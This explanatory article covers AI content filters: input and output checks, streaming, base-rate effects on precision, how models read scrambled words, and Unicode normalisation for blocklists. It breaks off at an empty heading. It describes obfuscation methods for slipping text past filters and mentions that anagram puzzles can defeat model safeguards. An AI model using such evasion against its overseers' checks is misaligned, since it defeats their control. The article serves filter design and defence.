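# Obfuscated text and permutation-invariant matching in AI content filters

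## Where text filters sit in an AI system and how they are scored

A content filter is a check outside a language model that blocks, flags or alters text on its way into or out of the model. Companies that run AI chat services use filters because the model does not reliably decline everything they want it to decline. The simplest filters compare a message with a blocklist of words, phrases or patterns that trigger the filter. Internet forums and online games policed swearing this way long before chatbots existed, and their users soon learned to evade the filters by misspelling words. Users of AI services now do the same, but their messages go to a language model instead of other people, and the model can often interpret a word with swapped or replaced letters.

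Permutation-invariant matching is a partial remedy for obfuscated text. It gives the same result whatever order a word's letters are in, so a listed word still triggers the filter when scrambled. It can also flag innocent words, because different words can have the same letters ("never" and "nerve", for instance). How much these false positives matter depends on where the filter sits, what happens to flagged text and how rare disallowed messages are.

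### One message, several checks

Suppose a cookery site offers a chat assistant, and its operator has blocklisted the word "marmalade" because a competitor sells under that name. When a visitor sends a message, the service runs an input check on the complete text before the model receives it. If the message fails, the visitor sees an error or a stock reply. Input checks delay every request a little, but Writer, a company that sells AI tools to businesses, notes in its documentation that a blocked request finishes sooner overall because the service skips the model call.

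A message that passes the input check may trigger a web search, and the service adds the results to what the model will read. The input check never covered those results. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, found that some services block content at the search stage as well as at input and output.

Then the model writes its answer, and an output check examines it. This second check is needed because a harmless question can draw an answer that the operator does not want shown. For example, the visitor asks about breakfast spreads in general and the model brings up marmalade. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) assembled about 29,000 pairs of prompts and responses for training output filters. Of the 12,837 harmful responses, 160 answered prompts with no harmful intent.

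Language models generate text in tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary. Some tokens are whole words and others are fragments, often with the preceding space attached. The model picks a token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats until the answer is complete. In one answer about the Opium Wars that Ablove and colleagues captured, the word "Opium" arrived as " Op" followed by "ium". A filter that checked each token separately would miss the word, so output filters have to join tokens before checking the text.

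### Checking an answer before it is finished

Most chat services show tokens on the screen as the model produces them, a practice called streaming, so that the user can start reading at once. An output check that runs during streaming has only the beginning of the answer to examine, and the offending part may come later. The service can hold text back until the check has finished, which makes the user wait, or show it immediately and cut off or withdraw the answer if the check fails, by which time the user has read some of it. Faster checks reduce both the wait and the amount of offending text the user might read, but don't eliminate either problem.

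NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, a manual page for its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, describes a filter that collects 200 tokens and then checks them together with the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk. The second check therefore covers tokens 151 to 400, although only tokens 201 to 400 are new text for the user. Without the overlap, a phrase that ran from one chunk into the next would be split between two checks and match nothing. By default, the user gets each chunk before the check runs. An operator can reverse the order, which prevents blocked text from appearing but delays every chunk by the length of the check.

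AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has the opposite default. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a synchronous mode, which scans each part of a response before releasing it, and an optional asynchronous mode, which releases the text immediately and scans it in the background. The asynchronous mode cannot mask sensitive information such as a phone number, because the number may already be on the user's screen. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* also describes waiting as the default and recommends streaming for low-risk uses where speed matters. This setting alone can cause two services with identical filters to expose their users to quite different amounts of disallowed text.

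Chunk size is the other setting to choose. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default interval of 50 characters for its agent service, so a 2,000-character answer needs about 40 checks. Larger chunks need fewer checks but delay more text at a time. Small chunks also work poorly with some filters. Li and colleagues point out that a filter trained on complete responses has to reread the growing answer at every step, and that it tends to stop harmful answers late because it is most accurate when most of the text is there. They instead trained a monitor for unfinished text, which scores each new token and halts the answer once a set number of tokens count as harmful. A lower number catches more harmful answers but also interrupts more harmless ones. On average, the monitor needed the first 18% of a response's tokens to come close to the performance of filters that read the whole response.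 The user still sees those tokens unless the service holds them back.

*Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes another approach, a filter that estimates how harmful the likely continuations of an answer would be. The larger version had an F1 score of 88.2 on complete inputs and 81.9 on streamed outputs. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a filter misses harmful text or flags innocent text. The two results come from different test material, so the gap between them is not a clean measure of how much streaming reduces performance, though a lower score on streamed text is expected.

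### A refusal is not always a filter

Developers also train models to decline certain requests, and to the user these refusals can look the same as a filter's intervention. The model generates a refusal token by token, like any other output. An external filter acts on the model's text and may stop the model halfway through a full answer.

The difference is clearer to programmers. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes what developers using its Claude models receive in each case. A request that fails an input check returns error code 400. When a classifier interrupts a stream, the response counts as successful (code 200) but has "refusal" as its stop reason, so developers who monitor only error codes will miss it. A refusal written by the model itself arrives as ordinary text.

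Li and colleagues argue for running an external filter behind a trained model because, without one, nothing stops a harmful answer from reaching the user when the training fails. Having two layers also complicates any test with disguised words. If a scrambled word gets past the filter and the model then declines to answer, the service has behaved as intended even though the filter failed. A tester who looks only at the final reply would wrongly count this as a success for the filter.

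### What the filters read and return

An exact blocklist checks text for listed words or phrases and returns a match or no match. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a typical one, which accepts up to 10,000 entries of at most three words each and applies them to both prompts and responses. This kind of filter needs the least computation because it only compares strings and doesn't run a model. A simple version that searched for the letters "ham" anywhere in a message would also match "champion" and "Birmingham". Comparing whole words avoids these false matches, but the filter still ignores context, so it cannot distinguish a complaint about a word from a use of it.

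Regular expressions, or regexes, describe patterns instead of fixed strings. The pattern "colou?r" matches both the British and the American spelling because the question mark makes the "u" optional. Another short pattern could match any booking number made of two letters and six digits. AWS lets customers add their own regexes to its filter for sensitive information. A regex returns the exact text that matched, so software can mask it and let the rest through. Regexes usually need about as much computation as a blocklist, although a carelessly written pattern can be very slow on certain inputs.

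A guardrail classifier is a trained model that labels text as allowed or disallowed. It processes the whole passage and can respond to meaning that no single word carries. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a moderation model that returns one overall flag, plus a yes or no and a numerical score for each category of harm. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes filters that likewise sort text by confidence across six categories. Scores do not block text by themselves, and OpenAI tells developers to review the results before showing an answer to a user. Running a classifier takes far more computation than searching a list, although OpenAI's rate-limited service is free for developers.

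The remaining option is to give a general-purpose language model the message and a policy written in plain words, then ask for a verdict, which can be a yes or no, a category or an explanation. *Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety* (2024), a survey, notes that a model prompted this way needs no further training, so the operator can change the policy by editing its text. This check usually takes the most compute, because a large model has to read the policy with every message and write a verdict. The boundary with classifiers is not sharp, however. The larger filter in *Predict, Don't React* has about 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and takes more compute to run than a small language model acting as judge. Operators can run the checks that need the least compute first and stop as soon as one blocks the message.

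Obfuscation means changing how text is written so that a filter misses it while the intended reader still understands it. The writer might replace a letter of "marmalade" with a digit, put spaces between the letters or change their order. An exact blocklist misses a word if one character differs from the entry. A regex catches the variations its author anticipated. Classifiers and language models do not rely on matching fixed strings, but their performance on odd spellings depends on their training data. Odd spelling is also poor evidence of intent, since people mistype, write in dialect and play with words. A filter that treats every irregular word as an evasion will block many of these people.

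### Counting the mistakes

Scoring a filter involves four quantities. Recall is the share of disallowed texts that the filter flags. The false-positive rate is the share of allowed texts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are disallowed. The base rate is the share of all texts that are disallowed, which depends on the traffic and not on the filter.

The table compares two filters, each with 95% recall, on a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are disallowed (a base rate of 0.1%).

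| | False-positive rate of 1% | False-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Disallowed messages flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Disallowed messages missed | 50 | 50 |
| Innocent messages flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Innocent messages passed | 989,010 | 998,001 |
| All flagged messages | 10,940 | 1,949 |
| Precision | about 8.7% | about 49% |

When innocent messages outnumber disallowed ones by 999 to 1, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of innocent messages is wrong in more than nine in ten of its flags, because that 1% is about ten times the number of disallowed messages. Precision equals rb / (rb + f(1 − b)), where r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and b is the base rate. At this base rate and 95% recall, precision exceeds one half only if the false-positive rate is below about 0.095%.

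OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes the same point with the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of ChatGPT messages and signs of suicidal thinking in 0.05%. These are signs of distress rather than rule-breaking, but they show how rare a real filter's target can be. At a base rate of 0.01%, the left-hand filter in the table would flag 95 messages correctly and 9,999 wrongly, a precision below 1%.

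Published test scores rarely reflect such conditions. In Li and colleagues' collection, about 44% of the responses are harmful. A filter with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 98.7% there, compared with 8.7% for the same filter in the table. F1 also depends on the share of harmful text, because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A score above 90 on a balanced test set is therefore little guide to how many innocent users a service will interrupt.

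The table assumes one decision per message, but a filter on streamed text may make dozens. If each of 40 checks on an innocent answer had a 0.1% chance of a false flag, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be almost 4%. Errors on neighbouring chunks are probably correlated, which would lower the figure, but an operator reading a vendor's false-positive rate needs to know whether it applies to a chunk or to a whole answer.

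Whether 9,990 false flags are tolerable depends on what happens to flagged messages. OpenAI's list of possible responses includes filtering the content, sending it for review and intervening with the user's account. If the left-hand filter blocked every message it flagged, it would stop 9,990 innocent messages in every million. If it instead sent them to a slower and more careful check, that check would process only 10,940 messages per million, about 1.1% of the traffic. A crude but sensitive filter is a reasonable first step in that case.

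## Why disguised text can pass a filter and still be understood by the model

Obfuscation works because a filter and a language model process the same message differently, so the filter can miss a word that the model recovers.

A toy filter that blocks only the harmless word "listen" would let through the message "Please lsiten to this recording". The filter splits the message at the spaces and compares each word with "listen", but "lsiten" has its second and third letters swapped, so nothing matches. The model receives the same misspelt word, but its training text contained many typing errors, so it will almost certainly respond as if the user had typed "listen".

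Scrambling a word more thoroughly doesn't help a user get past a filter that matches only exact spellings, because any misspelling already gets past it. Against a better filter, a spelling strange enough to get through may also be too strange for the model to understand. Operators could in theory close the gap by making the model worse at reading misspelt words, but that would hurt everyone who types badly, so in practice they work on the filter instead. A filter that ignores letter order entirely can flag too much. If it blocks "listen", it catches "lsiten" but also flags "silent", which the model correctly treats as a different word.

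### What survives in a disguised word

The model can recover a disguised word only because some information from the original survives. The kind of information that survives also determines which defence could work.

| Class | Harmless example | What stays intact | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | "lsiten" | Which letters the word contains, and how many of each | Permutation-invariant matching |
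| Substitution | "l1sten" | The look or sound of the word | Normalisation before matching |
| Insertion | "l-i-s-t-e-n" | The original letters in their original order | Removing the added characters, or matching across them |
| Encoding | A number in place of each letter | Only a rule for recovering the word | Decoding known schemes, and checking the model's answer |

Normalisation converts variant spellings and characters to one standard form before a filter compares them. It does nothing for "lsiten", which contains only ordinary letters. Permutation-invariant matching can handle scrambling with a letter-count signature, which records which letters a word contains and how often, but this signature changes when a digit replaces a letter. A filter therefore needs several defences, applied in the right order. If a writer scrambles a word and puts hyphens between the letters, the filter has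 to remove the hyphens before it counts the letters. Encoding is the hardest kind of disguise to filter, because a writer can in principle invent a new rule at any time.

Real text does not always fit the table. A missing letter, or a neighbouring key hit by mistake, leaves most of the word intact but preserves none of the four properties exactly. Filters can handle such cases with edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another, but this also makes them match more innocent words.

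Some alterations are invisible. *perturber* (2026) describes a service that alters text while preserving its meaning, so that developers can test language models. Besides visible changes such as typos, merged words, stretched words like "sooo" and accented letters, it can add characters that do not show on screen but add tokens inside a word, and control characters that make letters display in a different order from the one in which they are stored. A human moderator who looks at such a message sees a normal word and may conclude that the filter has failed for no reason.

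### How a model reassembles a broken word

A language model receives "lsiten" as token numbers rather than as the six letters a person sees. A common word is often a single token, but its scrambled form is usually absent from the vocabulary, so the tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) breaks it into fragments. Nothing in the fragments' numbers connects them to the original word. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) gives the example of "person" and "peorsn", which a model may receive as two unrelated tokens.

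Models learn to join word fragments from ordinary text, because tokenisers split rare words even when they are spelt correctly. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work that found neurons responding to "Libertarian", which the tokeniser had split into "Libert" and "arian". Researchers call this joining detokenisation and think it happens mostly in a model's early layers, the first stages of processing. If it fails, the model may lose access to the concept entirely, according to *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026).

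Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested an extreme case by giving three models ordinary questions split into single characters, with no explicit word boundaries. After each layer, they compared the model's internal state at each position with its vocabulary and checked whether the original tokens were among the five closest matches. At the best layer, the models had recovered between 51% and 97% of the original tokens, depending on the model and the question set.

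The model relied on the rebuilt words. When the researchers subtracted a word's component from the model's internal states, starting at an early layer, accuracy fell sharply. Subtracting it only in late layers had little effect, presumably because the model had already used the information. Blocking the exchange of information between letters of the same word in the first five layers also reduced recovery.

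The drop in accuracy varied a lot between models. Gemma-2-9B lost between 3.5 and 7.8 percentage points across four question sets, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B lost more than 30 on each. Qwen2.5-7B lost no more than about 9 points even though it rebuilt only about half of its tokens, so the recovery score is a poor guide to accuracy when comparing model families. Because the letters stayed in their original order throughout, the experiment helps explain why models cope with insertion but is weaker evidence about scrambling.

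*Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B models on correctly spelt words split into unusual fragments. The models could repeat the intended word more than 90% of the time, but they did no better than chance when asked to tell an oddly split word from a real misspelling. If models struggle to tell the two apart, the process that helps them recover split words may well help them read misspelt ones too.

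### From GPT-4 to GPT-4o

People can often read words whose inner letters are out of order, though more slowly. This fixed-ends scrambling is widely known as typoglycemia, after an internet meme that wrongly credited the finding to Cambridge University. *Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could do the same and whether they could read more heavily scrambled text.

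One study took 418 passages from news published between March and August 2023, recent enough that the models were unlikely to have memorised them. Some versions kept the first and last letters of each word in place, some kept only the first, and some scrambled every letter. Each model had to restore the original sentence, and its score was the share of the edit distance between the scrambled and original text that it removed. With every letter scrambled, GPT-4 removed about 96% and GPT-3.5-turbo about 73%. Without worked examples in the prompt, none of the open models did better than leaving the text alone.

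In a second task, models answered questions about a scrambled passage. Cao and colleagues scored each model on a scale where 0% was its accuracy when random letters replaced the words and 100% was its accuracy with the normal passage. This corrects for questions a model can answer without reading the passage. GPT-4 scored 87.8% with every word fully scrambled.

The first letter helped the models more than the last. The team also trained Llama-2-13b on text in which some words had two neighbouring letters swapped, much like ordinary typing errors. The model became much better at restoring scrambled words whose first and last letters stayed in place, performing about as well as a version trained on fully random scrambling. Ordinary typos in training data may explain part of the skill, although nobody outside OpenAI could check this for GPT-4.

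A year later, a broader study, *Mind Scramble* (Yu, Mao and colleagues, 2024), tested eight models on five datasets, altering characters, words and sentences in more than 20 ways. The table gives some of the results for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The first three columns of figures show how many problems each model solved, and the last two show how accurately it restored the text.

| Model | Solved, normal text | Solved, inner letters scrambled | Solved, all letters scrambled | Restored, inner letters scrambled | Restored, all letters scrambled |
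|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-2B | 59.3% | 29.8% | 6.5% | 53.2% | 16.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5% | 59.5% | 15.8% | 54.7% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.0% | 88.0% | 51.3% | 85.9% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4o | 91.8% | 89.8% | 82.7% | 97.5% | 93.8% |

Scrambling the inner letters of each word barely affected GPT-4o, but Gemma-2-2B solved half as many problems as it had with the original text. Problems with each word reversed were harder still, even though reversal follows a simple rule. Llama-3.1-70B solved only 3.6% of them, and GPT-4o solved 68.3%. A pattern that a person could use to decode the text is evidently of limited use to a model that processes text in fragments.

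The effect of scrambling depends heavily on the task. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage, even Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 68.7% when all letters were scrambled, and GPT-4o's did not fall. These scores overstate how much the models understood, because they could guess some answers by luck and others are common knowledge. The maths scores understate it, because one misread quantity can make an answer wrong even if the model understood everything else.

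Scrambled text also takes more computation to process, because scrambled words break into more tokens than intact ones. On BoolQ, scrambling the inner letters of words increased the number of tokens in GPT-3.5-turbo's prompts by 46.5% and made its answers take 18% longer. Separately, researchers have reported that anagram puzzles can defeat the safeguards of some language models.

### The word or its surroundings

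In "Please lsiten to this recording", a model could identify "lsiten" from its letters, or it could guess from the surrounding words that a verb such as "listen" belongs there. A filter that checks one word at a time can use only the first method. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two methods in *Word Form Matters*.

The researchers chose words of at least ten letters from a reading-comprehension dataset, each a single token when spelt correctly, which gave 7,556 usable samples. They varied how much of a word's interior they scrambled and how many of the surrounding words they kept, testing five levels of each, from none to all, for a total of 25 conditions. A typical scrambled word was "relatinioshp" for "relationship".

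The measurement compared two internal states in Llama models, one for the original word and one for the last fragment of the scrambled word. Each state is a vector, or long list of numbers. The cosine similarity of the two vectors, o and s, is (o · s) / (|o| |s|), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Wang and colleagues checked this measure by comparing how the model continued each text. When the similarity was higher, the continuations were generally closer to those for the correctly spelt word.

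In the first layer, the scrambled words did not resemble the originals. Similarity then rose through the model, almost to 1 for lightly scrambled words but only to about 0.5 for words with fully scrambled interiors. Removing context hardly changed this pattern, and even with no surrounding words, similarity dropped only slightly for lightly scrambled words. Wang and colleagues concluded that models depend mainly on word form. They also found that particular attention heads, components that move information between positions, concentrated on the fragments of scrambled words regardless of context.

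This result is encouraging for word-by-word filters because it suggests that they have access to most of what the model uses, but it probably understates the role of context. Llama models process text from left to right, so the internal state at a scrambled word can't reflect the words after it. Removing those later words could not have changed the score, although they might help the model when it composes an answer. Long words are also easier to identify without context because few other words have the same letters. "Relatinioshp" can hardly be anything but "relationship", whereas "form" and "from" become identical if a reader ignores the order of their inner letters.

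Sperduti and Moreo studied such ambiguous cases using sentences from the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. Each sentence contained a word whose middle letters can be rearranged to make another word. They hid that word and had BERT, an older and fairly small language model, use the rest of the sentence to choose between the candidates. BERT chose correctly in 96.6% of about 2.6 million sentences. When the candidates only had to contain the same letters, in any order, it chose correctly in 97.0% of about 36 million.

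BERT did much worse on some pairs, picking "spectre" over "sceptre" only 39% of the time when "spectre" was correct. The surrounding sentence was always spelt normally, so the experiment measured how informative context can be, not how well BERT reads scrambled text. Together with *Word Form Matters*, it suggests that letters are enough to identify most long words, and that context determines which word is meant when several fit the same letters.

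Models can still struggle with isolated words. *See the Text* (2025) reports a test in which models had to unscramble 3,200 single words without context or examples. The best model got 12.5% right. One baseline had 3 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about systems such as GPT-4o, but it shows that a small model may partly recover a word internally and still be unable to write it out.

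### Current models read typos well but not perfectly

Misspellings still reduce the accuracy of newer models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swapped two neighbouring letters in one word in ten, a much milder change than in the earlier studies. GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four reasoning tests fell from 90.8% to 85.8%. With extended reasoning, the drop was larger, from 90.5% to 81.8%. The accuracy of the open model Qwen3.5-9B fell from 86.9% to 70.2%.

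*Brittlebench* (2026) similarly found that Claude Opus 4.5's losses under typos and spacing changes were comparable to those of open models. These losses are a concern for someone who wants reliable answers, but they do little to help a filter's operator, because GPT-5.4 still answered the great majority of the altered questions correctly and a user whose disguised request fails can try again.

Most of the loss in accuracy came from the unfamiliar fragments that misspellings produce. Zhu and colleagues found that filler words such as "um" lengthened the prompt without much effect, whereas misspellings drew a disproportionate share of the model's attention to these fragments. Putting the original tokens back necessarily restored accuracy completely, since this recreates the original question.

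Zhu and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B sets of 100 questions with three kinds of error. Its maths accuracy stayed above 90% when words were replaced by others that sound the same, or characters by ones that scanning software mistakes for them, but fell from 95% to 79% when letters were swapped. For this model at least, substitutions that preserved sound or appearance were easier to read than reordered letters, so normalisation is at least as important to a filter as letter-order matching.

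The effect of an error also depends on what it changes. Among maths problems that the open models had originally solved, swapped characters made 77% of answers wrong when they affected a number and 33% otherwise. This is because swapping two digits produces another valid number, whereas a scrambled "marmalade" looks wrong and has one obvious correction.

Automatically correcting the text before the model read it did not reliably help. An ordinary spellchecker sometimes changed a word with swapped letters into the wrong dictionary word. A more elaborate method detected altered words fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.77 to 0.81 out of 1, but restored the original only 67% to 70% of the time. A blocklist filter's task is easier because it only has to check whether a misspelt word could be one of the listed words.

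### Why small classifiers are more fragile

Guardrail classifiers also process text as tokens, so they share the model's difficulty with spelling. Operators usually want them to be small because they add delay and cost to every message, but small models are worse at recovering scrambled words. In Yu and colleagues' test, Gemma-2-2B restored 53% of texts with scrambled inner letters, against 97.5% for GPT-4o. If a service filtered messages to GPT-4o with a classifier only as capable as Gemma-2-2B, GPT-4o could understand many disguised spellings that the classifier could not.

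This is an inference from general-purpose models, since none of these experiments tested a guardrail classifier. A classifier can flag a message without restoring the disguised word, because the rest of the text may reveal the meaning. The risk of missing a message is greatest when most of the evidence is in one disguised word, such as a product name in an otherwise ordinary question about breakfast.

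Small models have trouble with letters even in normal words. *Byte Language Models* (2026) compared models that read ordinary tokens with models that read bytes, the small units in which computers store characters. The smallest token-based model spelt real words correctly 51.7% of the time and the largest, with 3 billion parameters, 81.8%. The byte-based models scored at least 99.8% at every size. Yet the token-based models spelt random strings almost perfectly, probably because a tokeniser cuts a random string into very short pieces, which leaves its letters visible, but packs a familiar word into one token that hides them.

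A small classifier trained only on normal spelling may therefore have learned to associate a particular token with disallowed text while learning little about the letters in it. Swapping two letters replaces that token with rare fragments. Those fragments may never have appeared in the disallowed messages the classifier was trained on, so it may not treat them like the original token.

Training can reduce this weakness. Sperduti and Moreo trained small BERT models on Wikipedia text with the letters of each word sorted alphabetically. One version left the first and last letters in place. After 500,000 training steps, it averaged 0.675 on a standard set of language tasks, against 0.712 for a model trained on normal text. After two million steps it reached 0.709, although the normal model did not get the extra training. A version with all letters sorted stayed at about 0.694 however long it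 trained, which suggests that full sorting destroys some information. A classifier trained on sorted text would give the same result however a word's inner letters were scrambled, if the service sorted incoming text the same way.

### Altered spelling in the answer

Output filters have the same weakness, but here the user reads the disguised text. If the model writes "lsiten", an output blocklist that contains "listen" finds no match, but the user still understands the word. People are good at reading scrambled words, particularly when the first and last letters are in place.

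By default, a chat model tends to correct the user's spelling in its replies. *Broken Tokens?* found that models trained to follow instructions answered fluently even when they apparently treated the request as full of misspellings, whereas models without that training tended to continue in broken text. An output check is therefore worth having, if only because a scrambled word that gets past the input check may well appear in the reply with its normal spelling, where even a simple blocklist can catch it.

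That protection disappears if the model adopts the altered spelling, either because the user asks for it or because the model imitates the conversation. Altering spelling is an ordinary task for a language model. The test suite in *Byte Language Models* includes tasks in which a model must insert, delete, swap or substitute characters, and producing text token by token does not prevent a model from writing a word in pieces. As models get better at spelling, they will presumably also get better at producing altered spellings on request.

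The input and output filters therefore need to recognise the same range of spellings. An input filter that normalises text and ignores letter order gives incomplete protection if the output filter still searches for exact strings. Inserted characters also make words longer, so during streaming the overlap between chunks has to cover the longest disguised form that the filter should catch.

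## Undoing character substitutions before matching

A filter can catch many substituted and inserted characters by normalising the text and then running an ordinary blocklist on the result. It has to normalise the blocklist in the same way so that the text and the blocklist are in the same form when it compares them.

Variant characters exist because computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard that assigns the numbers, covers most of the world's writing systems, and many of its characters look alike. The *Unicode Abuse Overview and Tutorial* from M3AAWG, an industry group that works against spam and online abuse, gives the example of the Latin "o", the Greek omicron and the Cyrillic "о", which look identical in many fonts but have different numbers. A program that compares the numbers therefore won't match a word spelled with the Latin "o" to the same word spelled with the Cyrillic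 one.

In July 2000, scammers used the address paypaI.com, with a capital "I" in place of the "l", to trick people into revealing passwords. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) showed that language models of the time were just as easy to mislead. A single invisible, look-alike, reordering or deleting character could noticeably reduce a model's performance, and three broke most of the models they tested. They urged developers to clean text before processing it, but warned that not every defence would suit every application. One option was to render the text as an image and run character recognition on it, which recovers roughly what a person would see but takes much more computation than comparing strings.

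### One word through seven steps

Suppose the cookery site that blocks "marmalade" receives the word as shown in the first row below. The small square stands for an invisible character, and the last "а" is Cyrillic.

| Step | Text after the step |
|---|---|
| Text as received | `&#77;-ａ-r□-m-á-l-а-d-3` |
| 1. Decode | `M-ａ-r□-m-á-l-а-d-3` |
| 2. Apply NFKC | `M-a-r□-m-á-l-а-d-3` |
| 3. Remove invisible characters | `M-a-r-m-á-l-а-d-3` |
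| 4. Fold case and accents | `m-a-r-m-a-l-а-d-3` |
| 5. Replace look-alikes | `m-a-r-m-a-l-a-d-3` |
| 6. Replace digits and symbols | `m-a-r-m-a-l-a-d-e` |
| 7. Rejoin the letters | `marmalade` |

Decoding turns the bytes a service receives into Unicode characters. It can also cover escapes, which are codes that stand for characters, such as `&#77;` for a capital "M" in HTML, the language of web pages. Whether to decode an escape depends on the context. *Character Model for the World Wide Web* (2021), guidance from the web standards organisation W3C, describes a search for a French word in a document that uses an escape for "ç". The search fails in a plain text editor but succeeds in a browser, which decodes the escape first.

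NFKC is one of four standard forms defined in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026). Each form gives the same result for both ways of storing "Ç", as one character or as a "C" followed by a cedilla. NFKC also removes many differences in style. It converts the wide Latin letters used alongside Chinese and Japanese text into ordinary ones, splits the joined "ﬁ" into two letters and turns superscripts into ordinary characters. To do this, NFKC breaks characters into their parts, puts accents and other marks in a fixed order, then recombines them with their letters where a combined character exists. It doesn't change the Cyrillic "а" because that is a separate letter, not a style of the Latin one.

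An output filter that checks a streamed answer in chunks should join the chunks before it normalises them. The Unicode Consortium points out that joining two normalised strings can produce one that is not normalised, for example when the first ends in a letter and the second starts with an accent that belongs on that letter.

Case folding makes capital and small letters match. Unicode normalisation doesn't remove accents, so the operator must choose whether to fold those too. To fold "á", the filter splits it into an "a" and an accent, then drops the accent. The operator must limit this to certain scripts, because Hindi writes many of its vowels with combining marks, and dropping every mark would delete them.

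The last step joins runs of single characters that someone has separated with hyphens, spaces or dots. It leaves longer pieces alone, so it misses a word split into those. Deleting every space would be simpler, but it would turn "Al is ten" into "alisten", which contains "listen".

### Skeletons and their limits

For look-alike characters, the usual reference is Unicode Technical Standard 39, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026). It defines a test for whether two strings are confusable, meaning that a person could mistake one for the other, and is mainly concerned with identifiers such as usernames and web addresses. The software converts each string to a "skeleton" as follows:

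1. Put the characters in the order in which they would appear on screen, which can differ from the order in which the computer stores them.
2. Split accented characters into letters and marks.
3. Delete characters that are normally invisible.
4. Replace each remaining character with its prototype, which represents a group of look-alikes.
5. Split accented characters again, in case the replacements introduced any.

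Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical. The English word "scope" and the string "ѕсоре", typed entirely in Cyrillic letters, have the same skeleton.

A skeleton may be unreadable. The Unicode table replaces "m" with "rn", since the two look alike in many fonts, so the skeleton of "marmalade" is "rnarrnalade". This is harmless if the filter compares it with the blocklist entry's skeleton. However, "modem" and "modern" both become "rnodern", so a filter that lists one will flag the other. If one character resembles a second and the second resembles a third, the test also treats all three as equivalent, even if the first and third look different. The Unicode Consortium accepts that the test is sometimes too inclusive, because measuring how closely characters resemble each other would take much more computation.

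The standard also warns that skeletons "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers". They are meant for comparing a word in a message with a listed word, so a filter should not replace the message with its skeleton and pass that to the next step. For this reason, step 5 in the table uses a short list of one-to-one replacements instead. Skeletons can also change with each version of Unicode, so an operator who stores them has to recompute them after an update, whereas NFKC results for existing characters do not change.

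In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the developer paultendo found that 605 of the roughly 6,565 entries in Unicode's confusables.txt were still useful after NFKC for spotting imitations of Latin letters and digits in usernames. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, the same developer counted 793 look-alikes missing from the table.

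Replacing look-alikes everywhere would garble words in other languages. The Russian word "сор", meaning litter, would become "cop". An operator can restrict the replacement to words that mix scripts, but then a word typed entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes, such as "ѕсоре" for "scope", gets through. Some words also mix scripts without being disguised, such as the standard's examples "Toys-Я-Us" and "HλLF-LIFE".

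### Order and multiplying readings

Some steps only work in a certain order. If the filter replaced digits before decoding, and its rules turned "7" into "t", then `&#77;` would become `&#tt;`, which no longer encodes a character. NFKC should come before case folding because a bold mathematical "M" has no lowercase form until NFKC converts it to an ordinary "M". W3C advises applying folding and normalisation twice when using NFKC, since each can produce characters that the other needs to change.

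NFKC should also run before look-alikes are replaced. Old books often print "Congress" with a long s, as "Congreſs". NFKC correctly converts the "ſ" to "s", but the Unicode table of look-alikes maps it to "f", which would give "Congrefs". paultendo found 31 such conflicts, mostly involving decorative versions of the capital "I", zero and one. If NFKC runs first, the conflicting entries are never used.

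Neither order of case folding and look-alike replacement works for every input. The table maps a capital "I" to a small "l", so replacing look-alikes first and then folding case turns "LISTEN" into "llsten". Folding first gives "listen" but turns "paypaI" into "paypai", which no longer matches "paypal". It also turns the Cyrillic "В", which looks identical to the Latin "B", into "в", which does not look like a "b". A filter that has to handle all these cases needs to try more than one reading of the text.

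Web browsers have the same difficulty. One Cyrillic letter can look like "i" or "l", so Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, computes the skeleton of a web address twice, once for each reading.

Digits and symbols are even more ambiguous, because writers use them loosely. A "1" can stand for "i", "l" or the digit itself. If someone writes "lily" as "1i1y", each "1" has three readings, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 candidates, and only "lily" is a word. In general, n symbols with k readings each give kⁿ candidates, so ten symbols with three readings each give 59,049.

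A filter with a blocklist can avoid writing out all these candidates by comparing "1i1y" with "lily" one position at a time, checking whether each character could stand for the letter in that position. This takes four comparisons. The filter can instead convert "i", "l" and "1" to the same symbol, which leaves only one candidate but makes "ail" and "all" identical. Comparing position by position produces fewer false matches, but it requires the letters to be in their original order.

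### Invisible characters

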